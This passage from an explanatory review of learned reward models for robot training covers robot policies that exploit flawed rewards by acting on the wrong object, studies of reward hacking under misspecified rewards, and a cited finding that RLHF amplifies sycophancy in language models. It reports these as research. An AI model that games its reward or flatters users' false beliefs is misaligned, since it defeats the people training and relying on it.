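Successful demonstrations also provide labels for progress within an attempt. If a video has eight frames, the fourth gets a progress label of 0.5. Failed attempts are harder to label, because the robot might get halfway, drop the object and start again. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues avoid the problem by also training Robometer to predict which of two videos shows the instruction carried out better. A successful attempt is labelled as better than a failed one at the same task, so nobody has to decide how much progress the failed attempt made.

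They use three kinds of pairs:

- attempts at the same task with different outcomes
- attempts at different tasks, where the video that doesn't match the instruction loses and gets a progress label of zero
- a normal video and a copy that runs partly backwards, so that the robot appears to undo its work

The model receives eight frames from each video, so it cannot use the video's length as a sign of quality. The training data contain more than a million attempts by 21 types of robot, including many real failures.

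To measure the effect of each ingredient, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues ranked new attempts by their final scores and compared the ranking with the true order, using Kendall's tau. With progress labels alone, tau was 0.31. Adding comparisons raised it to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64. If there were no ties, the share of pairs in the right order rose from 66% to 82%. The correlation between score and time within successful videos stayed between 0.93 and 0.95, so it did not reflect the improvement.

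Artificial failures still mattered, since removing the reversed videos lowered tau from 0.64 to 0.48, while removing the comparisons with poor attempts lowered it to 0.59. The training method also helped independently of the data. Trained only on RoboReward's data, Robometer had an average error of 0.75 grades on RoboReward's benchmark, compared with 0.85 for the RoboReward model of the same size.

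### False successes that end an attempt

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues then used the reward models to supervise training on a real Franka arm. The reward model scored each attempt and determined when the robot had succeeded, which ended the attempt. People only reset the scene. As in the WidowX experiment, training chose the noise for a frozen policy. Training lasted 10,000 steps, or about 40 minutes. The baseline was the 4-billion-parameter RoboReward.

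In the first task, the arm had to take a bowl out of a tall dish rack and put it on a cluttered table. Success rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer and to 55% with RoboReward. In the second, it had to put a toy corn cob in a pot and then put the lid on. Success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward. Each figure is again based on 20 attempts.

The appendix gives the number of correct and false successes each reward model marked during training on the bowl task. RoboReward marked an attempt as a success if it graded the attempt 5 out of 5, and Robometer if its success probability exceeded 0.6. Of the 51 successes RoboReward marked, 6 were real and 45 were false. All 18 that Robometer marked were real. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues don't say who judged the true outcomes or how many real successes each model missed.

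Many of the false successes came from handling the wrong object, and the reward design encouraged this. The reward subtracted 1 point at every step until the reward model detected a success, and added a learned score between 0 and 1. If the learned score averages 0.5 along the way and reaches 1 at the end, an attempt that picks up the wrong object and ends at step 60 totals about −29. One that moves the bowl correctly and ends at step 150 totals about −74. The quick failure therefore earns more than the slow success, and it ends before the robot can correct itself.

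In the two-stage task, a false success advanced the robot to the lid stage, where the penalty per step was 1 point instead of 2. The base policy often dropped the corn near the pot, and RoboReward often scored this 5 out of 5. After training, the arm often dropped the corn in various parts of the dish rack.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to RoboReward, which was trained to grade an attempt once, after it ends. Repeated checks give it many chances to produce a false success. If a failing attempt had a 5% chance of receiving a mistaken score of 5 at each of 30 independent checks, 79% of failing attempts would end as false successes. Real checks on successive frames aren't independent, so the true effect would be smaller. The result therefore doesn't conflict with the gains on the WidowX arm, where the larger RoboReward model graded each attempt only at the end.

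RoboReward's policy also improved on the bowl task despite the 45 errors, so some of the learning signal must have been useful. Robometer made no errors on this task, but it may still be unsafe to optimise, since Luo and colleagues found that it also rewards acting on the wrong object.

### The case for collecting failures

In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy argue that robot reward models assign rewards that are too high because they were trained on too little bad behaviour. They tested three models on RoboArena attempts that people had scored from 0 to 100, and counted how often each model ranked two attempts in the same order as the human scores. ReWiND learns from demonstrations and altered copies of them. GVL prompts a general vision-language model (here GPT-5) to estimate progress. Robo-Dopamine is a vision-language model fine-tuned on progress labels.

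The three models agreed with people on 72% to 77% of pairs in pick-and-place tasks. Agreement fell to the low or middle 60s for turning objects and pouring, and to between 52% and 62% for using tools. Guessing would give 50%. In one video of a lid-lifting task, the robot knocked the lid into a bowl it had been instructed to avoid, yet all three models gave high scores. The robot was getting closer to the goal, which usually accompanies success in training data.

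Failure data are scarce partly because a robot has to act in real time and can break things, whereas a language model can produce thousands of bad answers quickly and without damage. Researchers also throw away many of the failures they record, because most robot policies learn by imitating good demonstrations.

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy tested whether adding examples of failures to GVL's prompt would help. Written descriptions of common failures made little or no difference. Videos of real failures improved agreement by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking up and pushing objects, where failures are easy to see. On harder tasks such as pouring and tool use, the videos helped only when they came with a score for each moment, which improved agreement by about 10%. In one video, the robot dropped a wiper, and GVL lowered its estimate at that moment only when the prompt included these scores.

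Those scores came from GVL itself. For each pair of attempts, the researchers sampled ten sets of scores, kept one that agreed with the human preference, and used the scores for the worse attempt as the example. The results are encouraging, but the examples showed known failures at the tasks being tested, so it is unclear how well the method would catch a new kind of failure. The researchers also didn't train a policy on the improved scores.

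The main practical objection to collecting failures is cost. Nobody can collect every possible failure, especially dangerous ones, so it might be better to build reward models that recognise when they are uncertain. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy reply that this also requires failures, because nobody can estimate a model's false-positive rate from successes alone. They mostly want laboratories and companies to stop discarding failures that already occur during testing and deployment. This would avoid much of that cost, though people would still have to label the results.

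In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) also call for better artificial failures to supplement real ones. They explain that reversed videos teach a model that backward motion is bad, but not how to recognise failures in video that runs forwards, such as a robot dropping an object. Changed instructions teach it to tell tasks apart, but not to recognise a failed attempt at the right task, such as putting the right object in the wrong place. A model can also learn to recognise signs of the editing instead of the failure.

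Training on real failures hasn't solved the problem so far either. Robometer's training data included many real failures, and the newer VLAC-Cut was trained on attempts with failures, setbacks and recoveries, but both models still miss most setbacks in new videos.

### Robot reward models in late 2026

In a survey published in November 2026, Liang, Lin and colleagues cover 114 methods and test 27 models on 1,117 videos of real robots. The labels record which parts of the task are complete at each moment, and credit disappears if the robot undoes its work.

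The best models are good at judging finished attempts. Among attempts at the same task, GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest final score to the most complete one at least three-quarters of the time, compared with less than half for random choice. Robometer and RoboReward were also useful as filters. The top-scoring tenth of attempts under each model contained about twice the usual share of full successes.

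Scores during an attempt were much less reliable. The table shows how often models noticed that a robot had lost progress, and how often it really had when they reported a loss:

| Model | Losses detected | Reported losses that were real |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward-4B | 4% | 21% |
| Robometer-4B | 26% | 18% |
| VLAC-Cut | 27% | 28% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, given the whole video | 24% | 74% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, given two frames at a time | 36% | 33% |

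RoboReward's five grades are too coarse to register most changes, which matters little if it only grades the end of an attempt. Larger versions of the same model did about as well as smaller ones, so scale alone is unlikely to fix this. None of the models could indicate that the camera had missed the decisive moment. When a view showed nothing relevant to the task, most models that compared two frames at a time still scored it as progress.

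Detection also depended on the kind of failure. General vision-language models detected dropped objects fairly often, but they were barely more likely to report a setback after the robot misplaced an object than at any other time. Specialised models did better, though none detected more than half of the misplaced objects. These errors are harder to detect because a wrong placement looks like success unless the model checks it against the instruction, whereas a drop looks like a setback in any task.

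## Robots that learn to act on the wrong object

A reward model that fails to detect a misplaced object may also give a high score to a robot that performs the right action on the wrong object. Luo and colleagues showed in October 2026 that training on such a reward can increase both true successes and wrong-object failures. In that case, even an independently measured success curve rises without revealing the added failures.

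### The middle drawer and the upper drawer

In the main experiment, a simulated robot arm is told to "open the middle drawer" of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. It counts as a wrong-object failure if it doesn't succeed and the upper drawer ends more than 20 mm further open than it began. All remaining attempts are "other failures", and most of them make little progress of any kind. The labels come from the simulator's record of the drawers' positions, which the reward models never receive.

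Like the WidowX arm's policy, the base policy was a diffusion policy, which turns random noise into movements. It had learned from demonstrations and had never trained on a learned reward. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned it for 40 rounds of 126 attempts each. The only reward was Robometer's estimate, based on eight video frames, of the probability that the robot had completed the task by the last frame. For comparison, they repeated the training with the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. They tested every policy on the same 512 random seeds.

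| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Simulator's completion signal | 31.1% | 15.7% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% |
| Robometer's published training recipe | 22.9% | 25.2% |
| RoboReward 8B | 23.1% | 25.7% |

Training on Robometer raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-object failures by 10.9. Training on the completion signal raised success by 13.9 points, and its 1.6-point effect on wrong-object failures could easily be due to chance. Success and wrong-object failures both rose in all five Robometer runs and in three repeat runs on another machine. The base policy, task and training algorithm were the same throughout, so the reward must have caused the difference.

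This barely shows in the success rate, which is only 3.7 points lower than under the completion signal. With five runs each, that difference could be chance, and someone who needs a learned reward usually has no completion signal to compare against. The success rate also leaves out some of the damage, because an attempt that opens both drawers can still count as a success. Over all eight Robometer runs, such attempts made up about half of the additional successes.

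For a second base policy, tested on a different drawer layout, most of the new wrong-object failures replaced attempts that had previously failed in other ways. This policy had already trained on both RoboReward and Robometer. Luo and colleagues trained it further on Robometer five times and compared attempts on the same seed before and after. Of those other failures, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes.

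Robometer's published recipe, which was used in the bowl experiment, has the same problem. In a related drawer experiment, its success test accepted 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes. It also accepted the failures earlier, at step 236 of 300 on average, compared with step 295 for successes, so a robot that opened the wrong drawer received fewer of the recipe's per-step penalties. On the bowl task, however, all the successes that Robometer marked were real.

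### The same policies on a real robot

Luo and colleagues then ran the policies trained in simulation on a real Franka arm, with a cabinet matched to the simulated one. For each reward, they tested three training runs with 40 trials each, and they tested the base policy with 120 trials.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on the completion signal | 20.0% | 10.0% |
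| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |

Training on Robometer made policies act on the wrong object nearly three times as often. Each Robometer policy opened the wrong drawer in 9 to 11 of its 40 trials, compared with 3 to 5 for each policy trained on the completion signal. The difference in success rate between the two groups of policies is too small to distinguish from chance.

In the experiment, the learned behaviour carried over to a real cabinet. But no policy was trained on the real robot, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about what happens when Robometer scores real video during training.

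### How an accurate reward hides the error

Before training, most people would check whether the reward separates successes from failures. Robometer passes this check. On the base policy's 512 attempts, its AUROC was 0.850, meaning that a random success outscored a random failure 85% of the time. But when successes were compared only with wrong-object failures, the AUROC was 0.539, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

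Both figures can be true because AUROC is an average over pairs. Every pair contains one success and one failure, and the failure is either a wrong-object failure or some other kind. If λ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object, then

$$A_{\text{all}} = \lambda\,A_{\text{wrong}} + (1-\lambda)\,A_{\text{other}}$$

The base policy had 72 wrong-object failures and 352 others, so the wrong-object share of failures, λ, is 72/424, or 0.17. The AUROC was 0.539 against wrong-object failures and 0.914 against the others, which gives an overall AUROC of 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850. How Robometer scores wrong-object failures has little effect on this total. The overall AUROC would still be 0.76 if every wrong-object failure outscored every success, and 0.93 if none did.

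Attempts by the second base policy and its trained versions come closer to that bad case. Across nearly 21,000 of them, the overall AUROC was 0.813, but wrong-object failures usually scored higher than successes (AUROC 0.372). In 13 of the 16 highest-scoring attempts, the robot opened the wrong drawer.

The same problem occurs in medical imaging. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) introduced the term "hidden stratification" for unrecognised subgroups in the data that can affect a model's performance. It found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subgroups. In robot training, the subgroup can also grow, because the policy produces more of whatever earns a high reward.

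Luo and colleagues scored the same videos again with different instructions to find out what Robometer's scores depended on. With "pick up the cup", every kind of attempt scored close to zero. With "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, and those that had opened the top one averaged only 0.60. Robometer therefore distinguished opening a drawer from picking up a cup, but did not identify the correct drawer. RoboReward also scored the wrong drawer higher, but by a smaller margin.

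Robometer's training data may explain this. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues took the mismatched videos from different tasks, so a model can reject most of them by recognising the general kind of task. Luo and colleagues recommend adding harder examples, in which the robot performs the same action on another object in the same scene.

The error also occurs with objects other than drawers. In an example from *TrustRoboReward* (2026), a robot told to put an onion in a pot leaves the onion on the table and places an egg on the pot. The two RoboReward models gave this attempt 4 and 5 out of 5.

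Other evidence is more favourable to Robometer. Liang, Lin and colleagues tested it on 34 failed attempts by real robots. In each attempt, the robot either made a suitable movement without the required effect or broke a constraint, for example by using the wrong object. Only 9% scored as high as the median completed attempt at the same task. But training can make a failure more common even if it scores lower than a success.

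### Which outcomes become more common

Luo and colleagues apply the reweighting formula, which multiplies each rollout's probability by exp(r/β), to whole classes of outcome. The share of a class c changes by the ratio of its average multiplier to the average over all rollouts. When β is large, optimisation is weak and exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, so

$$\frac{p_\beta(c)}{p_0(c)} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_0[e^{r/\beta}\mid c]}{\mathbb{E}_0[e^{r/\beta}]} \approx \frac{1+\bar r_c/\beta}{1+\bar r/\beta} \approx 1+\frac{\bar r_c-\bar r}{\beta}$$

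Here p₀(c) and p_β(c) are the class's shares before and after optimisation, r̄_c is its average reward under the base policy, and r̄ is the average over all rollouts. Under weak optimisation, a class grows if its average reward is above the overall average and shrinks if it is below. The correlation rule from the cup-and-shelf example thus applies to a kind of failure as well as to success.

On the drawer task, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall, so the other failures must have averaged about 0.18. At β = 1, the approximation multiplies the share of wrong-object failures by 1 + 0.61 − 0.32 = 1.29, raising it from 14.1% to about 18%. Successes rise from 17.2% to about 23%, and other failures fall from 69% to 59%.

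Wrong-object failures score slightly lower than successes, but they become more common here because they score far above the other failures, which make up most of the base policy's attempts. A reward that ranked successes clearly higher would not be enough to prevent this. If wrong-object failures averaged 0.40 instead of 0.61, the overall average would be 0.29 and they would still become more common. They would become less common only if they averaged less than about 0.27, the average for all the other attempts combined.

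Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the same condition for language models that agree with a user's false belief. Weak optimisation increases agreement if answers that agree have a higher average reward than answers that don't. The change is small when the base policy already agrees in nearly all or nearly none of its answers.

Luo and colleagues checked the size of the effect by reweighting the base policy's 512 attempts until their average reward had risen as much as it did in training. This predicted 9.7 points more success and 7.2 points more wrong-object failures, and the eight Robometer runs averaged increases of 10.0 and 10.2. Other predictions were much less accurate. For example, with a reward trained on outcome labels and the second base policy, the calculation predicted a 33-point gain in success, but training produced 16. Reweighting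 only changes how often existing behaviours occur, while fine-tuning can create new ones, so the rule predicts the direction of a change better than its size.

### When optimisation becomes strong

As β falls, the policy depends more on the highest scores and less on the averages. Suppose that every success scores 0.64, half of the wrong-object failures score 0.85 and the other half score 0.25. Wrong-object failures then average 0.55, and at β = 1 successes grow slightly faster than these failures. At β = 0.05, the failures that score 0.85 dominate, the ratio of wrong-object failures to successes is 33 times what it was under the base policy, and true success falls, as in ordinary over-optimisation.

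Luo and colleagues reached this stage with a more restricted policy. They froze the diffusion network and trained only a selector, which chose one of 24 fixed noise sequences to start from. In two runs with GRPO, the group-based algorithm described earlier, the selectors concentrated on the sequences that Robometer scored highest. Across 128 test attempts, successes fell from 22 to 8 and wrong-object failures rose from 22 to 107. Selectors trained on the simulator's completion signal succeeded in 112 of 128 attempts, so the 24 sequences included good ones.

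Wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of 20 such selector experiments, which used different tasks, rewards and algorithms. The reweighting formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the measured changes in wrong-object failures and 0.79 with the changes in success. Each prediction used the reward gain measured after training to set β, so these were not pure forecasts. The correlations do show that a single formula can describe both increases and decreases in success.

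### Predictions on a stacking task

The averages in the rule all come from the base policy, so the rule can be used to make predictions before training starts. Luo and colleagues tested this on a second simulated task, where the robot has to place a bright red cube on a wooden block while ignoring a decoy cube that is either blue or a very similar red.

The base policy learned from demonstrations, half of which stacked the correct cube and half the decoy, and it mostly chose a cube by its position. In one scene with the near-red decoy, 74% of its stacks used the cube in the first position, and 78% did after the two cubes swapped places. If training strengthens the preference for one position, stacks of one cube replace stacks of the other. The relevant comparison is therefore between wrong stacks and correct stacks, not all attempts.

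Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube in the second position. With the correct cube in the first position and the near-red decoy in the second, wrong stacks averaged 0.67 and correct ones 0.55, so the rule predicted more wrong stacks. With the cubes swapped, correct stacks averaged higher, and the rule predicted no increase in wrong ones. In a third version, the correct cube stayed in the first position and training alternated between the near-red decoy and a blue one. Robometer easily distinguished the blue cube from the correct one, and its low scores for blue stacks brought the average for wrong stacks down to about 0.45, so the rule again predicted no increase.

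All three predictions were correct. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in the first version and fell from 18% to zero in the other two, where success reached at least 84%. Training on the simulator's success signal eliminated wrong stacks in the first version too. Whether the same reward model helped or harmed training therefore depended on how the cubes were arranged.

The table covers all nine studies in which Luo and colleagues fine-tuned the full diffusion network. The comparison average is over all attempts for the drawers and over correct stacks for the cubes. The last column shows how much more wrong-object failures rose under the learned reward than under the simulator's signal, in percentage points. (Two rows use a modified version of Robometer, explained below.)

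| Study | Wrong-object average | Comparison average | Predicted increase? | Wrong-object rate before and after | Extra rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Yes (after training) | 14% → 25% | 9.2 |
| Drawer, RoboReward 8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Yes | 14% → 26% | 9.7 |
| Drawer, Robometer's recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | Yes | 14% → 25% | 9.2 |
| Drawer, second base policy, Robometer | 0.70 | 0.34 | Yes (after training) | 17% → 20% | 5.3 |
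| Drawer, re-rendered Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | No | 14% → 16% | 0.0 |
| Cubes, near-red decoy in second position | 0.67 | 0.55 | Yes | 20% → 69% | 68.8 |
| Cubes, near-red decoy in first position | 0.52 | 0.73 | No | 18% → 0% | 0.0 |
| Cubes, both decoys in second position | 0.45 | 0.67 | No | 18% → 0% | 0.0 |
| Cubes, near-red decoy in second position, re-rendered Robometer | 0.01 | 0.55 | No | 20% → 0% | 0.0 |

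The rule gave the right direction in all nine studies. Luo and colleagues made seven of the predictions before training and the two marked ones afterwards. This is good evidence for the rule, especially since four of the seven advance predictions were that nothing would go wrong. The studies are closely related, though, and six of the seven with advance predictions used Robometer in some form.

Applying the rule also requires judgement about which rollouts compete. If Luo and colleagues had compared wrong stacks with all attempts, as they did for the drawers, they would have predicted an increase in all three original versions of the cube task and been wrong about two. They chose the comparison they actually used before training, after seeing that the base policy selected cubes by position. On a more complicated task, it may be harder to work out which behaviours replace each other.

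### A check before training

The rule leads to a simple test of a reward for a particular base policy:

1. Run the base policy once on the evaluation set.
2. Label each rollout as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score all the rollouts with the learned reward.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures have a higher average score than the rollouts they compete with.

In these studies, the test needed between 120 and 512 labelled rollouts, while a single training run used 5,040 rollouts. A simulator can supply the labels automatically. On a real robot, a person would have to label the rollouts by watching videos, which is practical for a few hundred.

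Luo and colleagues applied the scoring to their hardware videos. Over the base policy's 120 real trials, Robometer's scores averaged 0.59 for wrong-object failures, compared with 0.34 for successes and 0.10 overall. Robometer would therefore fail the test on real images as well. Only 10 of the trials were wrong-object failures, so their average is imprecise, but the gap is much larger than the uncertainty.

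The test covers only failures that someone has labelled and that the base policy already produces. If the base policy never touches the upper drawer, there are no scores to average, but the policy could still learn through exploration during training that opening it is rewarded. Passing the test also doesn't make heavy optimisation safe, because a few very high-scoring failures can later come to dominate the policy's behaviour even if their class has a low average score.

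### Why gentler training did not help

Early stopping needs a peak to stop at, but here wrong-object failures grew from the first checkpoint. The table shows the average changes for the second drawer policy, with KL divergence from the base policy measured per decision:

| Training round | KL divergence (nats) | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
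| 10 | 0.46 | +1.1 | +0.7 |
| 20 | 1.01 | +3.1 | +2.0 |
| 30 | 1.62 | +6.2 | +2.7 |
| 40 | 2.15 | +8.4 | +3.8 |

Stopping at round 10 would have prevented most of the new failures but also most of the new successes. A stronger KL penalty has the same drawback, since the rule describes exactly what happens when optimisation is weak. The policies trained on the completion signal moved about as far from their base policy as those trained on Robometer (2.33 and 2.46 nats per decision), so a limit on divergence would not have distinguished between them.

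Subtracting Robometer's score for the wrong instruction, "open the top drawer", from its score for the correct one, "open the middle drawer", also failed to cancel the reward for opening the wrong drawer. The difference averaged −0.07 for successes, because they scored higher under the wrong instruction, and +0.02 for wrong-object failures, so training on it would favour opening the wrong drawer.

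A small success classifier, trained on 384 attempts labelled by the simulator, worked much better. Training the second base policy on the classifier's output raised its success rate by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. Multiplying the classifier's score by Robometer's gave almost the same result, so Robometer added nothing detectable. However, each task needs its own classifier and labels.

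### Putting the other objects back

Luo and colleagues also found a fix that needs no labels. After each simulated attempt, they restore the scene at each of the eight frames, return every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, and render the frame again. The robot and the named object stay where they were in that frame. Robometer then scores the new frames with the original instruction.

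If the robot opened the upper drawer, the new frames show that drawer at its starting position, so the attempt appears to have achieved nothing. The average score for wrong-object failures falls from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes falls only from 0.64 to 0.61. Wrong-object failures now score below the overall average of 0.27, and the check predicts no increase in them.

Training confirmed this. On the drawer task, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures rose by 1.9 points, almost the same changes as with the simulator's completion signal. In the cube arrangement where wrong stacks had reached 69%, they fell to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real robot, the policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the original Robometer policies, and succeeded about as often.

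A control experiment re-rendered the frames without moving any objects back. Wrong-object failures increased as before, so the repair works because it resets the objects, not because the images are new. A simpler rule, which gave no reward whenever an unnamed object moved by more than 1 mm, failed badly on the drawer task. Of the base policy's 88 successes, 85 had moved another drawer by more than 1 mm, and training on the rule cut successes to 25 out of 512.

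Resetting objects requires a simulator that can reconstruct the scene, so it can't be used directly when training on a real robot. It also assumes that the instruction names everything that should move, but "clear the table" names none of the objects the robot has to pick up. If the robot puts the right object in the wrong place, the reset changes nothing, because the named object stays where the robot left it.

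### What two simulated tasks leave untested

Drawers in one cabinet and cubes of nearly the same colour are hard for a vision model to tell apart, and the experiments don't show how often reward models confuse objects that look more different. The blue decoy suggests that this may be less common, because wrong stacks of the blue cube scored only 0.12 to 0.17 on average and none of the five selector runs with Robometer made them more common. The result for 34 failed attempts in the benchmark is also encouraging, but it counts failures that score as high as a typical success. By the rule above, a failure could score much lower and still become more common.

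Both drawer policies were small and specific to one task. The robot policies in the previous section had already learned many tasks and may respond differently to the same reward. The drawer policies also started with success rates of 17% to 23%, so training had many low-scoring failures to replace. A base policy that already succeeds in 90% of attempts would have a much higher average reward, and a wrong-object failure that scores slightly below a success would then become less common from the start of training.

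The full-network runs stopped after 40 rounds, when other failures were still common. If training continued until few of these remained, most attempts would be either successes or wrong-object failures, and Robometer scored the two almost equally on the first drawer layout. The outcome would then depend on small differences between these high scores, and the runs were too short to test their effect.

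## Whether accuracy and correlation predict success after training

Luo and colleagues' check requires someone to know which failures to label. Most developers use a simpler method: they measure how accurately a learned reward ranks held-out pairs, or how closely it correlates with the true reward, and pick the reward with the best score. This assumes that a reward with a better score will train a better policy.

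### Small errors and large regret

Regret measures how much true reward a policy misses. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, write it as

$$\text{regret} = \frac{J_{\max} - J(\pi)}{J_{\max} - J_{\min}}$$

where J(π) is the policy's average true reward, and J_max and J_min are the highest and lowest averages that any policy can reach within a chosen KL divergence of the base policy. If the best policy averages 0.9, the worst 0.1 and the trained one 0.3, the regret is 0.75.

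Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a learned reward with a low enough average error on test data guarantees low regret, even in the worst case. But they also prove that for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions on which a reward with that error can still train a policy with high regret.

How low a learned reward's average error must be to guarantee low regret depends on the data. Suppose a robot can deliver a cup (true reward 1), stand still (0.5) or drop the cup (0), and the test data contain 60% deliveries, 39.9% idle attempts and 0.1% drops. A learned reward scores the first two correctly but gives a drop 1.1. Its average error is only 0.0011, but the policy that maximises it drops the cup every time and has a regret of 1.

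If one attempt in a thousand is a drop, an average error below 0.001 would rule out a reward that scores a drop above a delivery. The errors of such a reward on the two behaviours must add up to at least 1, which adds at least 0.001 to the average even if the whole error falls on drops. But if only one attempt in a million were a drop, the same reward would have an average error of about 0.000001 and would train the same policy. A test error is therefore a poor guide to the result of training unless the test data include the behaviour that training might lead to.

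Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems persist when training penalises movement away from the base policy. Suppose that the base policy behaves as in the test data and that β, the weight on the divergence penalty in the reweighting formula, is 1. Drops then become as common as deliveries only if their learned score reaches 7.4, which makes the average error 0.0074. If drops are one in a million, the score has to reach 14.3, but the average error is only 0.000014. The penalty raises the scoring error needed to cause a failure, but as the failure becomes rarer, its contribution to the average error still shrinks. Capping the learned reward at 2 would help, because training could then raise the ratio of drops to deliveries by at most a factor of 2.7. The cap would also limit how much training could favour a rare good behaviour.

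### Positive correlations in four simulators

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found that policies exploited training rewards even when those rewards correlated positively with the true one. They wrote nine flawed rewards for simulators of traffic, a pandemic, blood-glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid, and trained policy networks of widely varying sizes. With five of the nine rewards, larger networks tended to earn more training reward and less true reward. In four of those five cases, true reward fell abruptly once the network passed a certain size. In the pandemic simulator, for example, the training reward left out political cost, and larger networks imposed restrictions before many signs of infection were visible.

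Pan and colleagues measured the Pearson correlation between the two rewards over 30 rollouts, once before 1% of training was complete and once when the training reward peaked. The correlation was lower after training but still high, and it was negative in only one case, a merging-traffic task that rewarded average speed instead of short commutes. The most strongly correlated pairs of rewards showed no exploitation and the negatively correlated pair showed the most, but a positive correlation did not rule out exploitation. Thirty rollouts also give only a rough estimate, since a measured correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true correlation of anything from about 0.2 to 0.7.

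The rollouts of a single policy differ partly through luck, which may explain why the correlation stayed positive. On a quiet road, traffic is fast and commutes are short whatever the policy does. Suppose that a small network's three rollouts score 4, 5 and 6 on both rewards, while a large network's score 7, 8 and 9 on the training reward and 1, 2 and 3 on the true one. The correlation is 1 within each policy, but replacing the small network with the large one raises the training reward by 3 and lowers the true reward by 3. Over all six rollouts the correlation is −0.54. (The earlier rule, that slight optimisation helps whenever the correlation is positive, assumes that the policy can choose which outcomes become more common. No policy can choose a quiet road.)

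Even a correlation that isn't due to chance can't show how long training will keep helping. Karwowski and colleagues explain this geometrically. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, which makes the average of any reward a linear function of those frequencies. The possible policies then form a shape with flat sides, and each reward rises fastest in one direction. If the directions for the learned and true rewards are less than 90° apart, training on the learned reward from inside the shape raises both at first. When training reaches a side, it has to turn, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

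For example, suppose a robot can adjust its care from 0 to 1 and its speed from 0 to 3. The learned reward is care plus speed, and the true reward is care minus half the speed, which puts the two directions 72° apart. Training raises care and speed together from 0 until care reaches its limit, where the true reward is 0.5. After that, only speed can rise, and the true reward falls to −0.5 as speed rises to 3. If the robot's top speed were 1, the true reward would never fall, although the angle would be the same. A smaller angle makes a fall less likely, but what the policy can do also affects whether the true reward falls.

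### A guarantee based on correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues, who define reward hacking as falling below the base policy's true reward, turn the correlation r on the base policy's behaviour into a guarantee:

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{learned}}}{\sigma_{\text{learned}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Each Δ is a gain in average reward over the base policy, each σ is that reward's standard deviation under the base policy, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' behaviour.

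The proof expresses both rewards in standard deviations and subtracts r times the true reward from the learned one. The remainder, which is the part of the learned reward that the true reward doesn't account for, has variance 1 − r² under the base policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of behaviour with divergence χ² can raise the average remainder by at most √((1 − r²)χ²). If the average learned reward rises by more than this, the average true reward must have risen too.

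In the cup-and-shelf example, r is 0.29 and the base policy succeeds 1% of the time. At β = 0.1, the learned reward has risen by 2.98 standard deviations and the square-root term is 2.85, so the formula guarantees a success rate of at least 5.3%. The actual rate is 8.3%. At β = 0.005, the guaranteed and actual rates are both about 0.2%. Someone who had labelled the base policy's rollouts to find r could have seen the guaranteed rate fall below the base policy's without labelling any new rollouts. However, the guarantee is sensitive to errors in χ². At β = 0.1, overestimating χ² by 10% would lower the guaranteed rate below the base policy's 1%.

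The formula also suggests training on the learned reward minus λ√χ², where λ = σ_learned√(1 − r²). The penalty is less than half as strong at r = 0.9 as at r = 0.29. The χ² divergence covers both the situations a policy reaches and the actions it takes in them. Including the situations makes no difference for a chatbot that answers once, but it does for a controller that acts repeatedly. In the glucose simulator, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the base policy's actions while the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

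Laidlaw and colleagues tested both kinds of penalty with hand-written training rewards. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better:

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
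| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The broader penalty did better in all three simulators, and in glucose control it recovered most of the possible gain. However, these results use the best penalty strength of those tried, and choosing it requires the true reward. In the pandemic simulator, the policy avoided disaster but still did far worse than one trained on the true reward.

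Training can't always use the guarantee. For any correlation between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment in which some policy improves both rewards, but no policy makes the right-hand side of the guarantee positive.

### Perfect rankings that teach slowly

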